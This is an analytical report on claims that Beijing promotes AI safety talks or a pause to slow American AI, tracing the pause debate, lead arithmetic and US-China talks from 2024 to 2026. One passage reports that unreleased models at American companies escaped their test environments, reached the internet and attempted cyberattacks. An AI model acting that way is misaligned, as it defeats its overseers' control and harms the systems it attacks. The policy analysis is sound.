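# The Claim That China Uses AI Safety Talks to Slow American AI

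## The accusation and the people on each side

Some American officials, commentators and industry groups accuse the Chinese government of encouraging AI safety talks and discussion of a pause in AI development so that the United States will hold back while China catches up. Doug Kelly, who heads the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, wrote in the spring of 2026 that Beijing "cannot out-build us" and so is "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes him and describes how often China now comes up when Americans argue about slowing AI down.

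The accusation assumes that the United States leads China in AI. Shortly before President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* put that lead at eight months. McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, called the gap significant but said Beijing believes it can catch up.

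People who make the accusation can mean any of three things. The orchestration claim is that Beijing directs or funds safety advocacy in America. The bargaining claim is that Beijing enters safety talks to win technology or relief from trade restrictions, without meaning to accept limits. The benefit claim is that an American slowdown would help China, whatever Beijing intends.

### Hawks, safety advocates and people who are both

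A China hawk sees China as the main threat to the United States and favours pressure over accommodation. An AI safety advocate wants governments or companies to slow AI development, or govern or test it more, because advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The two harms that come up most in talk of cooperation with China are misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to develop a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

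The two views are compatible, and several of the most important people in this debate hold both. McGuire thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate on dangerous models, but he wants "maximum pressure" on China in the meantime because he expects Beijing to bargain seriously only when it is far behind. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development on safety grounds and for denying China the best chips. The overlap dates back at least to the Biden administration. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, names Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford, among the people behind that administration's chip restrictions.

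Other people worry about China but dislike both safety rules and chip restrictions. David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar, criticized Biden's AI regulations, saying they helped Chinese competitors. He also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on chips China learns to make for itself.

### What they are arguing over

Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. The Trump administration tightened the rules on advanced chips just before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI, McGuire writes, which is why the subject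 comes up whenever the two governments discuss AI.

A pause halts the training or release of more capable AI models, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Both proposals usually cover frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, and not everyday uses of AI. Export controls can also slow a country's AI development. A China hawk can therefore favour using them to slow China while opposing a pause that the hawk believes would slow the United States instead.

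Official talks, which diplomats call track one, are meetings between government delegations, so the Chinese side states Beijing's position almost by definition. Unofficial talks, or track two, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. A Chinese scientist at a conference or on a panel in Washington may be stating a personal view, but the accusers and their critics disagree about how far someone who works in China can do that.

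Translation can also cause misunderstandings, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI tend to separate AI safety, which is about models that fail or escape control, from AI security, which is about theft, attack and threats to the state. An official Chinese text on AI *anquan* can cover all of these, along with the Communist Party's hold on power. An American who reads "AI safety" in the English version may therefore mistake a sentence mostly about political stability for a promise to keep AI under control.

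### From a prediction to an accusation

Technology companies cited China to argue against regulation well before anyone proposed a pause. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The argument about a slowdown in AI itself took shape in spring 2023.

In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said the pause should be "public and verifiable". Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it.

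People raised the objection about other countries at once. By 31 March, the Future of Life Institute had answered it in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) with three points: the pause would affect only the largest training runs at a handful of developers, nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may prove uncontrollable, and six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

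Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that he opposed a six-month AI pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023). He was predicting who would gain from a pause, and did not suggest that Beijing had asked for one. He had chaired a national commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". In the April interview he also said that people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails because few people in government understood the technology.

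Within a week, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would make companies submit chatbots for an official security assessment before offering them to the public. Fortune (2023) pointed out that China, which would supposedly benefit from an American pause, was now restraining its own firms.

In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further than Schmidt and treated China as a reason to reject almost any restraint on AI companies, not just one proposal. Most of his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which is nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*), dismisses the usual fears about AI. Near the end he turns to the risk he does take seriously, that China rather than the West will dominate the technology. Citing Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, "We win, they lose", he recommends letting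 American companies build as fast and aggressively as they can, with the aim of dominance everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

Marc Andreessen found it effective to bring up China when discussing AI policy in Washington, saying in July 2023 that the conversations then "go very differently" (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

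The argument was then used against a state bill and a federal executive order. In 2024 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks defended the decision, saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

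These arguments were predictions about who would benefit from a pause. By the spring of 2026, some critics were also making accusations about who was behind the call for restraint. After Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to join a panel on AI's dangers, Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign against American data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

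### Main events, 2024–2026

- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for what McGuire describes as the only government dialogue on AI safety of the Biden years.
- 29 April 2026: Sanders hosts the panel with the two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with AI among the subjects planned for discussion.
- June 2026: OpenAI publishes a report on Chinese influence accounts.
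- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei publishes his essay on pacing.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- November 2026: The dialogue's next round falls due, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on the 19th.

Beijing calls this dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses its name because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed replacing it. An American official who says "SI" in late 2026 may just mean AI.

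### Who has a stake

AI companies and their investors have the most obvious interest in people believing that restraint helps China. Andreessen's firm backs AI start-ups, and the writer Alan Jacobs noted in his annotations to the 2023 essay that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen earns. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster and loosen copyright limits on training data. Defense contractors also benefit. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make this argument sincerely believe it.

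OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to assign to a side than the investors. Both restrict access to their products in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security, but both have also called for cooperation with China on safety, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes. If the public came to see every such call as helping Beijing, the companies would be open to the same accusation.

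A good deal of political money backs the argument. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project has run television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme. According to Capelouto, WIRED reported in 2026 that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy (and a different person from David Sacks), described the method to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

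Chip sellers are in a more awkward position. Nvidia, which makes the most advanced AI chips, profits when American companies build without restraint, so it benefits from the case against a pause. But that case rests on the premise that China must not catch up, which is also the hawks' reason for barring Nvidia from selling its best products there. The company calls export controls "misguided" and holds that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

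The accusation threatens safety advocates because anyone who believes that calls for caution serve a foreign government has a reason to ignore them without weighing the dangers they describe. Advocates also have an interest in thinking well of Beijing's intentions, since a slowdown is much easier to defend if China might join it. One of their funders, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving, also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's strategy of containing Chinese AI. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder too, which is relevant because its article is so critical of the industry's motives.

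The Trump administration uses the argument while negotiating with Beijing. Trump resists stricter regulation because, he says, it could let China overtake the United States. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answered the Sanders panel by writing that the real threat to AI safety was any other country setting the global standard. By November, Bessent was promoting the new dialogue with Beijing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He would have trouble justifying the talks if the public believed Beijing's interest in safety was only a trick.

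Beijing wants access to chips, and it wants other countries to regard it as a responsible power in AI. It denies holding a rival back and accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Chinese people who favour tighter safeguards at home also have something to lose. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant there complained that the opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails.

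## How talks or a pause could slow one country and not the other

People often offer evidence for one of the three claims as though it settled another. For instance, a Chinese diplomat's complaint about chip restrictions is weak evidence of who pays American activists.

### Three claims and how to test them

Sam Lyman, a former speechwriter for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, is head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes American leadership in computing. In the institute's report *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), Lyman writes that China is "seeking to slow the American AI buildout while accelerating its own". Lyman blames three foreign sources for feeding opposition to American data centers: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American non-profits whose main funder lives in Shanghai, and European billionaires.

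Confirming the orchestration claim would require evidence of direction, such as instructions from a Chinese official or funding for AI campaigns traced to a Chinese state body. Agreement between Chinese state media and American activists is not enough, because both can object to data centers for their own reasons. Lyman leaves the question of formal coordination to American investigators, and the claim is unproven until that question is answered. It would be weaker if the advocates held their views before they had any Chinese contacts, or if Beijing were openly attacking the slowdown it supposedly wants. Lyman's evidence is also mostly about data centers, and someone who opposes one nearby may have no opinion about losing control of AI.

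Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He would look more likely to be right if Chinese negotiators kept steering the talks to export controls, sent no technical experts, and lost interest once Washington refused to discuss chips. He would look less likely to be right if Beijing accepted a limit that put its own labs at some disadvantage and let outsiders check it, without asking for technology. A request for chips would not by itself prove bad faith, since a government that fully intended to keep its promises might still want something in return.

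In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, President Trump cast the push as a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Although "conspiracy" suggests orchestration, the accusation presents China only as the beneficiary. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the claim more plainly when he said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

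Whether talks or a pause would benefit China depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work, how fast they advance while American labs slow down, and whether the Chinese government restrains them too. Beijing's motives can't show whether it would benefit.

The claim that a pause would slow only one country can therefore be true even if China has no strategy. Eric Schmidt's 2023 prediction did not involve one. Nor did that of a Microsoft executive, quoted in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, who said Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". The calls of September 2026 did not need prompting from China either. They followed several incidents, described in Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside American companies,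 reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. If the labs had slowed down that month, China might have gained even though the reasons for the decision were entirely American.

Beijing could also pay for a campaign that persuades nobody, or one that slows American labs that its own labs depend on.

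There is also some doubt about what counts as a benefit. The Nonzero essay argues that "Because China" is a reason to slow down, since one of the more plausible ways for America to lose is for AI to throw American society into chaos while China stays stable. On that view, a slowdown could leave the United States better off even if it shrank the technical lead. People who claim that a slowdown would benefit China usually assume that the size of the lead is what matters.

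### From a Chinese signal to a smaller lead

A Chinese strategy of this kind would have to work in five steps:

1. Beijing signals concern about the dangers of AI.
2. American officials or the public become readier to accept limits.
3. Limits bind American labs.
4. China does not match them.
5. The gap closes.

The orchestration claim describes a successful strategy only if all five happen. The benefit claim requires only the last three. The bargaining claim requires only the first, because China's negotiators succeed if they gain access to chips, even if no American lab slows down.

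The alleged strategy can fail at its first step if Beijing signals that it opposes a slowdown. Chinese state media called the September proposals an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao. On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Even if Beijing secretly funded calls for a slowdown, its public hostility would undercut them, because American advocates need to persuade people that China might join.

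Chinese concern about AI can also make Americans less willing to accept limits. When Senator Sanders brought two Chinese scientists onto his panel in April 2026, Bessent complained that the senator was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. The panel did not prompt Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centers, which he had introduced a month earlier. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the bill "idiocy" and warned that it would give China the advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a sentiment in both parties that the country must not lose the AI race or let any regulation hamper it. An endorsement from Beijing could therefore easily hurt a safety bill more than help it.

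Even Americans who favour limits may fail to impose them. Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. That left voluntary promises from individual companies, which do not oblige other American developers to do anything. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators with access inside the company, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

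The effect of a pause also depends on what it limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and points out that AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. A moratorium on new data centers would limit AI even less directly, since labs could keep training models in their existing ones.

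The assumption that China would carry on at full speed is the step that gets the least scrutiny. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. On James Lindsay's podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, called the idea that America must race because China will not slow down "complete BS". He argued that China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does, and that most of its labs care more about getting good-enough AI into industry than about reaching human-level AI first.

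But Graylin also said that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". This supports his argument that America can adopt its own rules without slowing down much, but it weakens the case that China is already holding back. A country can regulate chatbots strictly while its most capable models improve as fast as before, and the claim that China would benefit from talks or a pause depends on how fast those models improve.

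China could also sign an agreement and break it in secret. The harm to the United States would depend mainly on how soon someone noticed. If inspectors caught a violation after two months and American labs resumed work at once, the damage would be roughly two months of Chinese progress, however long the agreement was meant to last. McGuire doubts that anyone could verify such an agreement at all. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower and finds that inspectors have less time to catch a violation as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a cheat who restarts research in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's main example, the two countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable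 from the start.

### How much of the lead would go

Some arithmetic shows what would happen if the limits did bind American labs and China did not match them. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

New lead = L − T(c − u)

If the United States leads China by L months and a slowdown lasts T months, the change in the lead depends on how much each country slows. During the slowdown, American progress runs at u times its normal pace and Chinese progress at c times its normal pace. The United States therefore makes T × u months of normal progress and China makes T × c, so the lead shrinks by T × (c − u) months.

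The table uses McGuire's estimate of an eight-month lead and a slowdown of six months.

| Illustration | u | c | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| America at half speed, China at normal speed | 0.5 | 1 | 5 months |
| America at half speed, half of Chinese progress copied | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.5 months |
| Full American pause, China at normal speed | 0 | 1 | 2 months |
| Full American pause, half of Chinese progress copied | 0 | 0.5 | 5 months |
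| Both countries at half speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 months |

In the rows with copying, half of China's progress comes from its own research and continues as before. The other half depends on new American work and slows with it. When America drops to half speed, China's pace falls to 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75.

If the United States paused AI development while China continued at its normal speed, an eight-month American lead would be gone in eight months, or in sixteen if the United States slowed to half speed instead. The Future of Life Institute's view that six months is too short for China to catch up is therefore correct if the lead is eight months, though a six-month pause would reduce that lead to two months. If the lead is six months, as Gan assumes, the same pause would eliminate it.

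Slowing China's progress protects the American lead just as well as speeding up America's. This is why Amodei can ask for slower development and tighter export controls in the same essay. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says the United States should not make it easier for China to catch up. That could mean both restricting chip sales and preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. If such measures cut China to half speed, American labs could also run at half speed for as long as they liked without losing any of their lead, at least by this arithmetic.

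The formula is crude. For example, it assumes that copying stops when American labs stop, but Chinese developers could keep learning from models that already exist. Gan handles this more carefully by assuming that the follower absorbs a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The follower therefore learns less as it gets closer, and a halted leader stays ahead for longer than the raw lead suggests. In a scenario Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, while the simple formula with c = 1 would give six. The scenario's numbers are consistent only if about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge. That figure follows from the assumptions and is not a measurement of how much Chinese labs copy.

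Computing power matters a lot in the same model. A follower that is still six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

The same lead in months can mean a larger or smaller gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the second half of an eighteen-month rise in capability takes only about three months. A two-month lead near the end of that rise represents more capability than an eight-month lead at the beginning. An agreement that kept the lead at the same number of months could still leave the United States less secure, because the follower would need less time to catch up later if the leader stopped.

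A smaller lead can also matter to people who care only about safety. When Gan assumes that the follower keeps racing, two rules that lower the leader's own risk of a catastrophe raise the risk for the world. Both rules delay the leader late in AI development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too. A safety advocate who accepts those assumptions has reason to worry about a slowdown in only one country, whatever Beijing intends.

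### What a country in second place wants

A country that is behind in AI might want the leader restrained, most obviously so that it can catch up, but also out of fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China, fearing that the system will rapidly improve itself, threatens war. To prevent this, the two governments sign a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China might also get access to the previous generation of models.

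That agreement limits the United States far more than China and may also give China technology, so an American reading its terms might take it for a Chinese trick. In the story, though, China is afraid of what the American system could do. A government can be both afraid and opportunistic, so a Chinese request for American restraint is weak evidence of China's motives.

McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only if it is far behind the United States in AI, because of this kind of fear. Chinese leaders would then see even modest limits on the United States as worthwhile. They would have little leverage, and McGuire expects they would be more likely to comply with an agreement because they would fear American retaliation if they cheated.

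But a follower who still hopes to catch up has good reason to refuse limits that apply equally to both sides. Salib and Goldstein start from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. In the last row of the table, both countries slow down equally and the lead stays at eight months. That would reassure an American worried about China, but Beijing would have to accept second place for as long as the deal lasts.

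Chinese memories of the Cold War add to the suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes say that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. Much like the American hawks, these experts see the other side's talk of safety as a way to win.

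The leading country may also refuse a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join one as a game between two countries, one ahead of the other. The leader would stay out if it was confident of winning, valued victory highly and saw little risk of catastrophe. But with plausible values for victory and that risk, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning could do better by joining. If it still held back, the other country could offer concessions to get it to join.

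## What the official talks have produced since 2024

Since May 2024, the American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and major military decisions, and that each government should warn the other about serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to slow or limit the development of any AI model.

### Geneva, May 2024

McGuire, who led American AI policy toward China at the time, says the Biden administration sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting to explain which AI dangers it thought the two countries most shared. He says Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on AI chips. He presents the meeting as evidence for the bargaining claim.

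Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Singer writes that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese foreign policy specialists wanted Washington to lift the controls. But Singer's explanation is milder than McGuire's, saying only that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

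The accounts may not be independent. McGuire was well placed to know what happened but had a stake in how well the American side had prepared. Singer gives no source for the description of the meeting, and both writers work at American think tanks.

If both are right, the choice of delegates is better evidence for the bargaining claim than the complaint is. Chinese officials often object to the chip controls, so an objection in Geneva is weak evidence about whether they would also have discussed safety in good faith. But a government that wanted to compare ways of testing models would probably have sent someone who tests them.

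Singer also mentions "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease the controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Of everything in the two accounts, this passage comes closest to showing that Beijing tried to trade safety promises for chips, but Singer does not say who suggested the deal or which measures Beijing would have promised.

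### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the agreement. If so, the meeting, which Singer counts as a failure, led to an agreement within six months.

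McGuire calls the statement sensible and important, but he doubts that it can serve as a template for harder agreements, which would probably constrain China's development of AI. He also thinks nuclear weapons are likely a "class of one", and he expects that neither country would willingly give up the advantages of using AI in any other military capability.

Beijing promised to keep decisions about nuclear war in human hands without winning any relief from the chip controls, which counts slightly against the bargaining claim. But it gave up little, because few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a machine, and the promise places no limits on AI labs.

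In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed building on the statement. Sun wanted other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join it, and wanted China and the United States to work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to rule out.

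After Geneva, the governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. McGuire acknowledges that Beijing had long sought a dialogue. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for official talks to resume. Beijing's interest in talks is consistent with either a hope of getting chips or worry about AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but did not say what it would cover. Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. According to Concordia, he said the aim of the talks would be to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

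The timing was probably due in part to Mythos, a model Anthropic had released in April. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in both capitals. Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon, which would give each government reason to worry about the other's companies as well as its own.

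Bessent wanted to control who could get dangerous models. That would not necessarily slow the labs that build them, but it could hurt Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that month against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter. Cai also said China would not accept risk-assessment rules that the United States had written alone.

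Shortly before the summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". His remark applied to both countries, and in Concordia's account he did not propose any particular limit, though someone who already suspected Beijing could hear it as an invitation to slow down.

Other Chinese experts also had modest hopes. Xiao Qian, who works at the same Tsinghua research center as Sun, considered a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. She also suggested that the two governments set up a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. The American government formally proposed something similar four months later.

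Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after eighteen.

### New York, September 2026

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

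Chinese officials said little about AI afterwards. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade. It mentions AI in a single sentence at the end and does not mention the American proposal.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade consultations makes it easier to exchange a promise about AI for a concession on something else. Ten days before the meeting, Thorbecke (2026) had warned against this in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, arguing that the governments should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest.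 Greer's refusal to discuss chips only partly separated the two subjects, because the same officials were also negotiating tariffs.

The choice of delegates in New York is also weaker evidence against Beijing than it was in Geneva, where only the Americans brought technical experts. In New York, both governments put economic and trade officials in charge. Working-level teams continued the talks the next day, and some of their members may have known more about AI.

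### Washington, September 2026

According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi called for AI safeguards when he visited the White House on 24 September, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If Beijing hoped the visit would persuade Trump to restrain American companies, it did not.

The White House published the results late the following night. It said the two countries had set up a dialogue on the technology's dangers and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They would hold the next exchange by November and open a channel for communicating about incidents.

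Beijing announced the same dialogue and channel. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Beijing kept saying "AI". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the term three days after the White House announcement, when a reporter asked him about the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

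The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

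These statements give the accusers some support, since Chinese officials were asking for rules and American officials were refusing them. But global rules would presumably apply to Chinese companies too, and neither Guo nor Wang called for a pause or slower development. Beijing also has a reason to want such rules that is unrelated to slowing anyone down. Thorbecke writes that it sees the power to write them as a source of influence, and it has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

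The incident channel was the most practical result, but the governments left much of it undefined. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

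The channel could put the United States at a disadvantage. If an unreleased American model escaped its test environment, a useful warning to Beijing might also reveal what the model could do. The United States has more to lose from such disclosures because its models are more advanced. But the channel would be a poor example of China using safety talks to slow American AI, because Washington proposed it and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

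Bessent said future discussions could also cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The American government itself therefore suggested discussing the loss of control of AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

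On 10 November, Bessent said the next Trump-Xi summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the governments to compare testing methods and ways of keeping people in charge of AI. The governments had not committed to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new restrictions also covered data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met three days after that, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in an interview that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

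As Bessent describes it, the agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, which is more than McGuire thought the two countries would accept. But it may not require either military to give up much. Bessent did not define a "major" action or say how much a person would have to do. An army might still comply if AI found the targets and planned the attack, and an officer approved it. The agreement also concerns military use of AI and does not restrict how labs develop it.

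According to BigGo Finance, Trump said he and Xi had also agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both had taken much the same positions in September.

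Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit did not settle the dispute over chips either. It is unclear whether officials held the separate session of the AI dialogue that the White House had promised for November. Reuters' account of the summit, carried by AsiaOne, mentions only the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

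### Has Beijing offered safety in exchange for chips?

The best evidence for the bargaining claim is still the Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats raised the chip controls and brought no technical experts. Neither McGuire nor Singer describes a specific Chinese offer to accept a safety measure in return for chips.

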